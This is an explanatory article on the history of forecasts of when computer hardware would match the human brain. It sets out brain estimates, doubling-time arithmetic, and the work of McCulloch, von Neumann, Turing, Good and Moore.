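# Forecasts of when computer hardware would match the human brain, from vacuum tubes to molecular switches

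## How a brain is compared with a computer, and how a date follows

Since the 1940s, scientists have compared the human brain with the computers of their day by the number of working parts in each, how fast the parts act, how much they store and how much power they draw. Early computers lagged far behind on most of these measures but improved quickly, so some scientists calculated the year in which a machine would match the brain. The best-known of these forecasts come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both used them to argue about when artificial intelligence (AI) would match human intelligence.

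Every such forecast needs a figure for the brain, a figure for present machines and a rate at which machines improve. The figure for the brain needs the most explanation.

### Neurons, synapses and switches

A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving and sending signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. The axon's far ends meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving there can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the receiving cell's voltage up or down. The size of that push is the synapse's weight. It changes with experience, and neuroscientists widely believe that learning and memory depend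 on these changes. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz.

A neuron can be compared with a computer's switching elements because it either fires a spike or doesn't. A switching element is any component that can change between two states, such as a relay, a vacuum tube or a transistor. The comparison simplifies the neuron considerably, as the neurobiologist Liqun Luo explains in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018). Dendrites add up as many as thousands of inputs using continuously varying voltages, and most neurons in the retina do not spike at all. A transistor has three terminals, while a typical mammalian neuron takes input from about 1,000 others and sends output to about as many.

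The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, a figure that goes back to a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the four counts from the published averages and got roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. A sample this small only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, and their data put the average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. The figure of 100 billion used in many older forecasts has even less support, since Goriely could find no study behind it. Forecasters rarely need more than the order of magnitude (the nearest factor of ten), and 86 billion is accurate enough for that.

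Only about 16 billion of these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The review lists three studies with averages between 10 and 21 billion. Writers in the 1940s and 1950s used ten billion for the whole brain, a figure closer to a modern count of the cortex alone.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report by a philosopher for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the standard modern reference for synapse counts among forecasters. It uses 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in total. A separate review, *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*, gives about 7,000 per cortical neuron and 1.5 × 10^14 in total, both within Carlsmith's ranges. Dividing the review's total by 7,000 yields about 21 billion neurons, so it seems to cover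 only the cortex, and the total for the whole brain should be somewhat higher.

Firing rates are less settled. Neurons can exceed 100 hertz in bursts, but seldom do. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) puts the average at 4 hertz, against a theoretical maximum of 500, and reports that a spike reaching a synapse triggers a release of chemicals only about 20% of the time. Carlsmith prefers 0.1 to 1 hertz, mainly because of the brain's limited energy supply. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He still regards 10 hertz as possible, though less likely, so his range spans a factor of 100.

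The brain uses about 20 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts its needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, which is 1.67 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or 19 watts. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, also gives a figure of 20 watts and notes that the computer he was typing on required 80. The same figure works for a brain at rest or at work, because demanding mental tasks add only about 5% to the energy the brain uses at rest, according to a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), *The metabolic costs of cognition*.

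### Four yardsticks

A brain estimate is a figure for what a machine would need to match a human brain. Forecasters have based such estimates on the number of elements, the number of elements multiplied by their switching rate, storage, and energy. The choice matters because a machine can be ahead of the brain on one measure and far behind on another.

The simplest method compares the number of neurons in a brain with the number of tubes or transistors in a computer. It ignores speed, so a transistor that switches a billion times a second counts the same as a neuron that fires once a second.

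Multiplying the number of elements by their switching rate fixes this. Most modern authors count synapses, since each spike acts on every synapse it reaches. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Carlsmith gets 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. He then has to convert these into units that apply to computers. Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or moving a number from one place to another. Newer ones use FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs a machine does per second, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, because the work in one instruction differs from machine to machine.

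In the simplest conversion, each synaptic event counts as one FLOP, the addition of the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. After allowing for more complicated things that neurons may do, Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software. Published estimates extend far beyond that range in both directions, but the examples below use 10^15 for convenience. That figure estimates how much computation would be enough, and the minimum might be much lower because a machine need not work the way a brain does.

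The mathematician Alan Turing reported in 1950 that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he inclined to the lower values. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, assume one bit per synapse, arrive at no more than 10^15 bits, and estimate that disks of that capacity would have cost at most about $50,000 at 2017 prices. Nobody knows how many bits a synapse holds. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, derive 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, about 60,000 times the 10^15-bit figure, but this is a maximum from an idealised model of neurons arranged on spheres. Disk capacity alone is also not enough, because a processor needs quick access to its data. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to hold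 all the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

The energy yardstick compares the power a machine and a brain draw for the same work. The brain can also be compared with the minimum energy that physics allows, but published estimates differ widely. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times that minimum. Ma and Guo put the brain's power at only 1.26 times the limit. The gap probably comes less from the measured energy, on which there is little dispute, than from differences in what each pair counts as computation.

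Whether a computer is faster than a brain depends on what is measured. According to Luo's essay in Nautilus, a personal computer can perform 10 billion additions per second, while a neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times per second, so the computer's basic operation is ten million times faster. But the brain's synapses work at the same time, and on Carlsmith's figures they produce a total of 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, at least 1,000 times the computer's total.

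The other case is Frontier, which was the fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared. It performed 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 million watts. Compared with a brain estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, Frontier was about 1,700 times faster and drew about a million times the power, so the brain performed roughly 600 times as many operations per watt. By these figures, Frontier had far exceeded the brain's speed but was nowhere near its energy efficiency.

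### From a gap to a date

A forecaster who has settled on a yardstick still has to say whose machine is meant. A government can buy what a household cannot, so most forecasts fix a price and follow price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Carlsmith gives two data points for 2020. A V100, a graphics processor much used for AI, delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, or 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku delivered about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for about $1 billion, or 4 × 10^8 per dollar. (The billion includes development costs, and the V100 price leaves out the computer around the chip, so the comparison flatters the V100.)

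The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that capacity at the chosen price doubles every T years. After t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). Setting the grown capacity equal to the brain estimate and solving for t gives

years to wait = doubling time × log2(brain estimate ÷ present capacity)

where log2 of a number is how many times one must double 1 to reach it. A millionfold gap is about 20 doublings, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If each doubling takes one year the wait is 20 years, and if each takes two years it is 40. The year at the end of the wait is the hardware date.

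| Gap to close | Doublings | Wait at 1 year each | Wait at 18 months each | Wait at 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Millionfold | 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| Ten-millionfold | 23.3 | 23 years | 35 years | 47 years |
| Billionfold | 30 | 30 years | 45 years | 60 years |

For the same brain estimate, the hardware date depends on the buyer's budget and on how quickly price-performance doubles. If the brain is estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s, Fugaku was already 400 times faster in 2020. At the V100's price-performance that year, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the estimate. Closing that gap takes 6.6 doublings, which puts the date around 2033 if each doubling takes two years and around 2027 if each takes one.

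The formula is also fairly insensitive to errors in the brain estimate. A tenfold error adds or removes only 3.3 doublings, however long the wait. The disagreement over whether a brain has 61 or 99 billion neurons amounts to less than one doubling, the tenfold uncertainty about synapses to 3.3, and the hundredfold spread in firing rates to 6.6. Even Carlsmith's ten-thousandfold range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, amounts to only 13.3 doublings, though that is still 13 years at one year per doubling and 27 at two. An error in the figure for present capacity has the same effect.

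The date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the estimate of the brain's computing power, because an error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. If a forecaster expects a doubling every year and it takes two, the wait doubles, whatever the size of the gap. With a millionfold gap, misjudging the doubling time by one sixth moves the date as far as misjudging the brain by a factor of ten. With a billionfold gap, one ninth is enough. The forecasts that look furthest ahead therefore depend most on the trend. They also depend on the trend staying steady, which it may not. If ten doublings take one year each and the next ten take three years each, the wait is 40 years, but a forecaster who measured the pace during the first ten would have predicted 20.

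### Hardware dates and AI timelines

A hardware date is the year in which a machine of a stated price matches a given estimate of the brain's computing capacity. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most human intellectual work. A computer with enough speed and memory still needs software, which the formula for the hardware date leaves out. To derive an AI timeline from a hardware date, a forecaster also has to assume when the right software will exist.

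The premise could be that software will be ready by the time the hardware is, that it will follow within some number of years, or that cheap hardware will itself make the software easier to find. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both saw the need for some such premise. Moravec argued that computer power set the pace of AI research, and Kurzweil gave a chapter of his 2005 book to the software question. If the software comes from machine learning, the premise has to cover the computing needed to train a system as well as to run it. Carlsmith deliberately omits this premise. He does not discuss how hard the software would be to create, and he warns that his figures do not imply brain-level AI any time soon.

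The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* illustrates how large the gap can be between matching a brain's hardware and reproducing its behavior. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Computers had more elements than that before anyone had built a transistor. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

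## 1943–1958: neurons counted as relays and vacuum tubes

Comparing the number of neurons in a brain with the number of switches in a computer makes sense only if neurons and switches do similar work. The argument that they do goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of networks of neurons. According to Piccinini (2004), nobody before them, Alan Turing included, had used the mathematical notion of computation in a theory of the mind or brain. Six years later, in *The Brain Computing Machine*, McCulloch (1949) described the brain to electrical engineers as a digital computer made of ten billion relays, which are electrically operated switches.

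### The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

The McCulloch–Pitts neuron is a simplified model of a nerve cell. It has one output and any number of inputs, each either excitatory or inhibitory. Time passes in equal steps. If the number of excitatory inputs carrying a pulse at one step is at least the cell's threshold, and no inhibitory input carries one, the cell sends out a pulse at the next step. Otherwise it stays silent. The mathematician John von Neumann needed only thresholds of one and two to explain the model in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*.

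A cell with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both inputs fire, which is the logical operation "and". If its threshold is one, it fires when either input does, which is "or". "Not" is harder, because the cell has to fire when its input is silent. It needs constant excitation and one inhibitory input, so that it fires at every step except after a pulse on the inhibitory line. McCulloch pointed out that scallops have cells in their eyes that keep firing until light falls on them, and he thought the constant background activity of the human brain served the same purpose. With "and", "or" and "not", one can build every other logical operation.

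McCulloch and Pitts proved that, in von Neumann's paraphrase, a finite network of these cells can carry out any behavior that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. The engineer Claude Shannon had already applied a similar logic to circuits of relays, so the same kind of mathematics now covered telephone switches and nerve cells, and it became reasonable to ask how many relays would match a brain. According to an account at Carleton College, von Neumann borrowed McCulloch and Pitts's symbols for his 1945 report on the EDVAC, an early stored-program computer, and called the machine's parts "organs" and "neurons".

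The theorem gives no upper limit on the size of the network. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann guessed that scientists might need 10 or 20 years to describe everything the nervous system outwardly does. This estimate covered only writing the description, so it was not a forecast of a thinking machine. He suspected that a network built from the description would be much larger than the real brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. He also doubted that words were the right tool for describing some abilities. He thought nobody could explain in a practical number of pages what makes two shapes look alike, and that the wiring of the visual brain might itself be the shortest description available. If so, the best evidence for how many elements are enough is the number in an actual brain, which McCulloch and von Neumann both used as their starting point.

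### Ten billion relays and Niagara Falls

McCulloch compared neurons, which he treated as living relays, with three kinds of artificial switch. Neurons were faster than electromagnetic relays, about as fast as thyratrons (gas-filled tubes), and about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes, in which a small voltage on a wire grid controls a current of electrons. He thought neurons fired about 20 times a second on average, well above the rates most researchers now consider likely.

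He told the engineers that a vacuum-tube computer with as many relays as a brain would not fit in a large building, and that it would take Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. By his count, the ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer, had some 10,000 tubes, and so no more relays than a flatworm.

Von Neumann's figures for the ENIAC provide a check on the Niagara comparison. The machine used 150 kilowatts for about 20,000 switching elements, or 7.5 watts per element, so ten billion elements would draw 75 gigawatts. The Niagara River carries roughly 6,000 cubic metres of water a second, and a drop of about 50 metres at the falls releases about 3 gigawatts. McCulloch's machine would therefore have needed the power of about 25 Niagaras. He was right about the cooling, since 75 gigawatts would warm the river by only about 3 °C.

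McCulloch had proposed powering a much smaller machine from Niagara a few months earlier. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, presented at a symposium in September 1948, he reasoned that a tube works a thousand times as fast as a neuron, so ten million tubes could match ten billion neurons. The falls could not have powered the larger machine, but ten million tubes at 7.5 watts each draw 75 megawatts, about a fortieth of what the falls release.

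McCulloch's two versions differ by a factor of a thousand because in 1948 he multiplied the number of elements by their speed, while in 1949 he counted only the elements. The 1948 method also explains his remark that von Neumann was limited to about a thousandth of a human brain. Ten thousand tubes, each doing the work of a thousand neurons, equal ten million neurons, a thousandth of the brain's ten billion. By the 1949 method, the same computer equals only a millionth of a brain.

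McCulloch thought neurons were also far cheaper than anything engineers could make. If a human being cost a million dollars to produce, each neuron would cost a hundredth of a cent. Neurons also used very little energy. The printed text of his address gives 2.4 watts for the whole brain, but this looks like a slip. He derived the figure from a heat output of a quarter of a kilocalorie per minute, which is about 17 watts, close to the modern figure of 20.

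He did not forecast when a machine would catch up, but he said engineers could not hope to compete until they could print a tube's electrodes on plastic with films one molecule thick between them. Even then, they would have to imitate the way a large neuron responds to particular combinations of as many as a thousand incoming fibres. He found the arrangement of electrodes on the transistor, then about a year old, the most exciting parallel so far. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that some computer engineers deplored his analogies but agreed with him that computers needed better memories.

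### Von Neumann's ratios

The most careful comparison of the period is in von Neumann (1958), *The Computer & the Brain*, a short book published the year after his death. He began with the machines. A large computer of the time had between 3,000 and 30,000 "active organs", his term for switching elements. Electromagnetic relays had taken about 10^-2 seconds for each elementary action, and vacuum tubes had cut this to between 10^-5 and 10^-6. Transistors and other solid-state devices took about 10^-6 seconds and would probably reach 10^-7. In the book's clearest forecast, which concerns component speed, he expected still newer devices to bring the time down to between 10^-8 and 10^-9 seconds within a decade.

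He had to decide what counted as a neuron's reaction time. A pulse takes a few times 10^-4 seconds to cross a synapse and trigger the next cell, but that cell then needs about 1.5 × 10^-2 seconds to recover before it can respond normally again. He preferred the longer figure because it determines how often a component can be used. He estimated each neuron's volume and power by dividing the brain's totals, about 1,000 cubic centimetres and about 10 watts, by 10^10 neurons, which gave 10^-7 cubic centimetres and 10^-9 watts.

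| Von Neumann's estimates | Neuron | Vacuum tube | Transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act and recover | about 10^-2 seconds | 10^-6 to 10^-7 seconds | 10^-6 to 10^-7 seconds |
| Width of the part that controls the signal | a few times 10^-5 cm | 10^-1 to a few times 10^-2 cm | just under 10^-2 cm |
| Volume per element in a whole machine | 10^-7 cm³ | about ten times the transistor's | 10 to 100 cm³ |
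| Power per element | 10^-9 watts | 5 to 10 watts | as little as 10^-1 watts |

From these he concluded that the neuron had an advantage of 10^8 to 10^9 in both volume and power use, while artificial parts were 10^4 to 10^5 times as fast. (The power figures fit the transistor better than the tube, which by his numbers used up to 10^10 times as much power as a neuron.) Dividing the first advantage by the second shows that, per unit of volume or per watt, the brain performed about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second as a computer.

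In 1948 von Neumann's estimates had given the neuron an overall advantage of about a million, since he judged a vacuum tube to be a billion times as bulky and power-hungry as a neuron and somewhat more than a thousand times as fast. By his rough numbers, engineers had cut this advantage a hundredfold, to 10,000, in under ten years, although some of the change may be rounding. He did not treat the two figures as points on a trend or apply his forecast of switching speeds to the calculation. If parts reached switching times of 10^-8 to 10^-9 seconds and stayed the same size, their lead in speed would grow to between 10^6 and 10^7, and the neuron's overall advantage would fall to about 100. Von Neumann used his figures to explain why brains and computers are organised so differently, whereas a later forecaster would have used them to estimate when computers would match the brain.

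His explanation starts from the size, energy use and speed of the components. Neurons are small and slow and use little energy, so an efficient brain uses a great many of them at the same time. Tubes and transistors were bulkier and faster and used more energy, so an efficient computer had fewer of them and made each perform many operations in sequence. He therefore expected large natural systems to be highly parallel and large artificial ones to be mostly serial.

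He also warned against treating the two arrangements as interchangeable, as the figure of 10^4 does. Some steps of a calculation need the results of earlier steps, so no number of extra parts will let a machine do them all at once. Conversely, a machine that works through a parallel task one piece at a time needs extra memory to store each result until it is used. McCulloch's machine of ten million tubes has this problem. Each tube stands in for a thousand neurons and can only deal with them in turn, so the machine must store the state of the other 999 elsewhere in the meantime.

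Von Neumann was also unsure whether the neuron was the right unit to count. If a neuron fires in response to particular combinations of synapses, and not just to the number of pulses arriving, the right unit might be the synapse. He thought counting synapses would raise the brain's number of elements by a factor of 10 to 100. Modern synapse counts would raise it by much more.

### Why the artificial parts were so big

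Von Neumann had explained the neuron's lead in the 1948 lecture. In a vacuum tube, the grid controls the electrons across a space about a millimetre deep. The corresponding part of a neuron is its membrane, which he took to be about a micron thick, a thousand times thinner. The controlling voltages differ by about the same factor, tens of volts against tens of millivolts, so the electric fields are nearly equal. He concluded that the difference in scale accounted for nearly all the other differences, because a factor of a thousand in length is a factor of a billion in volume. As a result, the ENIAC weighed 30 tons but could handle only 20 ten-digit numbers at once, or about 700 bits.

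He blamed the size of vacuum tubes on their materials. Engineers were using pieces of metal set close together with only a vacuum between them. If the gap is too narrow, the small vibrations that are always present can bring two pieces into contact. When the pieces are at different voltages, the current may solder them together and permanently break the part. A nerve membrane, by contrast, usually re-forms after an injury. Asked about self-repairing machines, he said that the instability of industrial materials was not a matter of principle and would presumably lessen with time, but he didn't say how long that would take. Physicists were soon proposing smaller and more stable components.

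Unreliable parts limited the number of elements as well as their size. A fast computer might perform 10^12 operations on a single problem, and in much of the calculation one error could ruin the answer. The acceptable failure rate was therefore well below one in 10^12, but engineers considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10^9 operations. Von Neumann showed that extra parts could help. If a machine errs once in 10^10 operations, it makes about 100 errors on a problem of this length. Three such machines, connected so that they compare results after every operation and adopt the majority result, fail only if two err on the same operation. The chance of that happening anywhere in the problem is about one in 33 million.

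He saw the lack of a theory as a further limit. Brains keep working when cells fail, but engineers of his day stopped the machine to find the fault, a caution he attributed to ignorance. He thought it unlikely that anyone could build much more complicated machines without an advanced mathematical theory of automata, and inconceivable that anyone could build one as complicated as the brain without it. He expected the computers of the next few years to have 2,000 to 6,000 switching elements, fewer than the ENIAC, because designers had found better ways to provide memory. Later machines might grow again, but probably not beyond a few tens of thousands of elements with the techniques of the time. The brain's 10^10 neurons would still outnumber those elements by about a million to one, and he gave no date for closing the gap.

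### How much a brain remembers

Estimates of the brain's memory varied far more than estimates of its size. McCulloch imagined memory as a series of snapshots, taken as often as ten times a second, or about 10^10 over a lifetime. He guessed that each snapshot contained fewer than a thousand marks, each present or absent, and arrived at a total of 10^13 bits. This was more than the number of connections he believed there were between neurons, so he suggested that memories were held in smaller units, about the size of a protein molecule.

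Von Neumann's estimate in *The Computer & the Brain* is nearly 30 million times higher. It is a single multiplication:

14 bits per second × 10^10 neurons × 2 × 10^9 seconds = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

The 14 bits are the number of distinct impressions he thought a typical sensory receptor could accept per second, and 2 × 10^9 seconds is about 60 years. To calculate a memory capacity from these figures, he had to assume that every neuron acts as a receptor and that the brain never truly forgets anything. He mentioned some evidence for the second assumption but didn't describe it.

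Most of the disagreement is about how much information the brain stores. McCulloch estimated at most 10,000 bits a second, while von Neumann estimated 140 billion. Von Neumann's assumption that all neurons are receptors is hard to defend, because most neurons receive their signals from other neurons, and his calculation counts the same information again each time one cell passes it to the next. McCulloch noted that only about a million cells carry signals from each eye to the brain. Von Neumann's method, applied to those two million cells alone, gives about 5.6 × 10^16 bits for a lifetime of vision, a five-thousandth of his total.

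Von Neumann compared his estimate of the brain's memory with the 10^5 to 10^6 bits of a contemporary computer and did not find the difference unreasonable, given the difference in the number of switching elements. But brains had only about a million times as many switching elements as computers, while these figures gave them at least 10^14 times as much memory. He wrote that scientists were as ignorant of where memory resides as the Greeks who located the mind in the diaphragm.

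### Turing's date

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with about 10^9 bits of storage to play the "imitation game" well. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Playing well meant that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly.

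The storage figure is a tenth of the lowest estimate he gave for a whole brain. He believed that people use only a very small fraction of their storage for higher kinds of thinking and most of the rest for visual impressions. A machine that only had to hold a typed conversation could leave the visual part out. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. About 10^7 bits was already practicable in 1950, so storage had to grow a hundredfold in fifty years.

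Turing was not worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to neurons were already about a thousand times faster. He regarded this as a margin of safety that could cover losses elsewhere. He said less than von Neumann about the difference between a few fast parts and billions of slow ones. A thousandfold advantage in speed would not make up for a millionfold difference in number, but it would not need to if he was right that the imitation game required only a small part of what a brain does.

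Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years could fill 10^9 bits, if they never had to discard anything. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. McCulloch had reported a similar argument about real brains. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had calculated that human chromosomes could carry enough information to specify the connections of only about ten thousand neurons, so McCulloch reasoned that people inherit a general plan and that chance and experience settle the remaining connections.

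In 1949, von Neumann had considered a different worry about programming, that very fast computers would finish their problems sooner than people could plan and code new ones. In a passage reproduced in The Science Bookstore's *History of the Future* (2011), he rejected this objection, arguing that past problems had been small because the machines were slow, and that people would give faster machines longer problems. This is a good answer for scientific calculation, where a short program can keep a computer busy for days, but it doesn't address Turing's difficulty, which was that nobody knew what program to write.

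Turing's forecast combined an AI timeline with a hardware requirement. Computers had met the requirement by 2000, when a new personal computer commonly had 64 or 128 megabytes of memory (128 megabytes is just over 10^9 bits), but that year's programs could not play the imitation game at the level he had described.

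## 1959–1975: the first dated forecasts

In 1950, Turing attached a date to a storage requirement, but he derived neither from the number of neurons in the brain. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on codebreaking during the Second World War, made three forecasts between 1958 and 1965 of a machine intelligent enough to design its own successors. Each time, he used the number of neurons to judge how hard or how expensive the machine would be to build.

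### Good's guess of 1978

I. J. Good made the earliest of these forecasts in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1.5. Counted from the lecture, that gives a central date of 1978 and a range of 1972 to 1988. He was assuming that someone would succeed within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not.

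He arrived at the 20 years by weighing a few considerations, not by calculation. The main one against an early date was the size of the human cortex, which he put at five billion neurons with 20 to 80 dendrites each. He added that a chimpanzee has almost as many neurons, which suggests that a machine could have nearly the right number of parts and still fall well short of a person. In favor of an early date, he expected that within ten years electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons, as well as small, cheap and more reliable. Engineers could also choose their designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been wasteful and blind.

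Three years later, Good (1962) gave a single year instead of a range. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he guessed 1978 for a machine that people could educate, teach about its own construction and then ask to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought the hardest step was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby to then cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby.

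Good cited the neuron count in this essay only to explain why he had put the cost high. The cortex, he said, has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, which makes 10^12 dendrites. (In 1959 he had given ten billion as the number of neurons in the whole brain, and half that for the cortex.) He then conceded that he might have overestimated, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. If each component could handle a million dendrites in turn, a million components would be enough.

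The essay doesn't connect the cost with the year. To derive one from the other, Good would have needed to know how much somebody would pay and how quickly prices were falling.

He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. If there were one, computers would still transform information retrieval, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired. In a note he considered whether any brain above a certain size, natural or artificial, might become too hard to organise, which would explain why people are not cleverer. He preferred the simpler explanation that a larger head would make the human body top-heavy.

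### The price of ten billion neurons

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He supposed that simulating all the neurons in a human being might cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron.

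He doubted that anyone would provide so much. Another author had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100 billion to the world, and Good thought backers would put up at most about a thousandth of that. This budget of £100 million was worth about $280 million at the time, so the price was some 360 times too high and would have to halve about 8.5 times. Assuming an artificial neuron would have cost $10 in 1964, the machine becomes affordable in about 1973 if prices halve every year, and in about 1981 if they halve every two years. Good's guess of 1978 falls between these dates, though he did not do this calculation and may have meant the $10 as a future price.

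By then he seems to have been moving away from 1978. In the 1965 paper he expected that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would encourage donors to make large grants for further development. A machine that depended on those grants could not have been ready in 1978. He now forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) put the date at about 1993 or 1994.

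He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. One doubling in hardware performance per dollar would cover that difference, so on this reasoning the date when hardware matches an ordinary brain is also, to within a year or two, the date for an ultraintelligent machine.

Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a survey of AI research for Fortune magazine, reported a far higher estimate of more than $1 quintillion (10^18 dollars) for copying all the brain's cells and connections, even at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. The article's own description of the brain does not support that figure. It gives ten billion neurons with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections. The total of $10.5 billion is less than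 half the cost of the Apollo programme. Some neurons have as many as 10,000 connections, according to the article, but even if all of them did, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the reported figure. The total reaches a quintillion only if every neuron connects to every other.

### Why fast parts would not be enough

Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980. A neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, so the computer would have a roughly millionfold advantage in speed. Von Neumann had already observed that a few fast parts can replace many slow ones only if they do the work one step after another. Good thought a millionfold advantage would probably not be enough for that, so the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with very many of its parts working at the same time.

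Good's argument depends on counting synapses. He gave the cortex five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each. Even 1,000 per neuron makes 5 × 10^12 synapses, and dividing by the machine's millionfold speed advantage leaves five million units that must all work at once. He did not print this division, but in his conclusions he mentioned a machine with millions of units operating in parallel. If he had counted only neurons, the same division would have given 5,000 units. A speaker at a then-recent engineering meeting had suggested 300,000 synapses per neuron, which would raise the number of units from five million to 1.5 billion.

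Modern figures support a weaker version of Good's conclusion. Neurons fire far less often than they could, so his comparison of maximum rates overstates what the brain does. Even so, matching Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second would require between 10,000 and a million parts, each handling a billion events per second.

Good himself had a doubt about the argument. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may do the same work many times over to guard against errors. A machine made of reliable parts could leave out the repetition, so he thought it "just possible" that such a machine would not have to be ultraparallel. But he also thought it very wasteful to build a machine with most of its parts idle at any moment, like the computers of his day.

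He worried less about storage. He reckoned that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and existing machines could hold that many. Human memory produces the right item with a speed he found nearly magical, and he suspected that only a parallel machine could match that speed.

Connecting so many units was a problem. Good suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver with a range much shorter than the machine. Two units would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and a closer match would make the connection stronger. The machine could learn by adjusting its tuning, and nobody would have to wire millions of parts together.

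### The date that Moore's trend implied

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published the growth rate that Good's forecasts lacked. He observed in *Electronics* magazine that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling roughly every year. The number was then about 50, and he expected it to reach about 65,000 by 1975. Moore was writing about the cost of electronics and had no brain estimate in mind, but anyone who accepted ten billion neurons as the target could have extended his trend to estimate when a chip would have that many components.

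Ten billion is about 154,000 times 65,000, which is 17.2 doublings. At one doubling a year, a single chip would have as many components as the brain was thought to have neurons in 1992. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time he expected to two years, which moves the date to 2009. Processors in fact passed ten billion transistors in the mid-2010s. The choice of what to count matters as much as the pace:

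| What the components have to match | Number | Doublings after 1975 | Date at 1 year each | Date at 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, as commonly counted at the time | 10^10 | 17.2 | 1992 | 2009 |
| Dendrites, by Good's 1962 figures | 10^12 | 23.9 | 1999 | 2023 |
| Synapses, at the low end of modern estimates | 10^14 | 30.5 | 2006 | 2036 |

About 154,000 of the chips that Moore expected in 1975 would together have contained ten billion components. The $280 million that Good thought obtainable would have bought them if they cost no more than $1,800 each. By this count, a government could have afforded a brain's worth of switches in the mid-1970s without waiting for a single chip that held them all.

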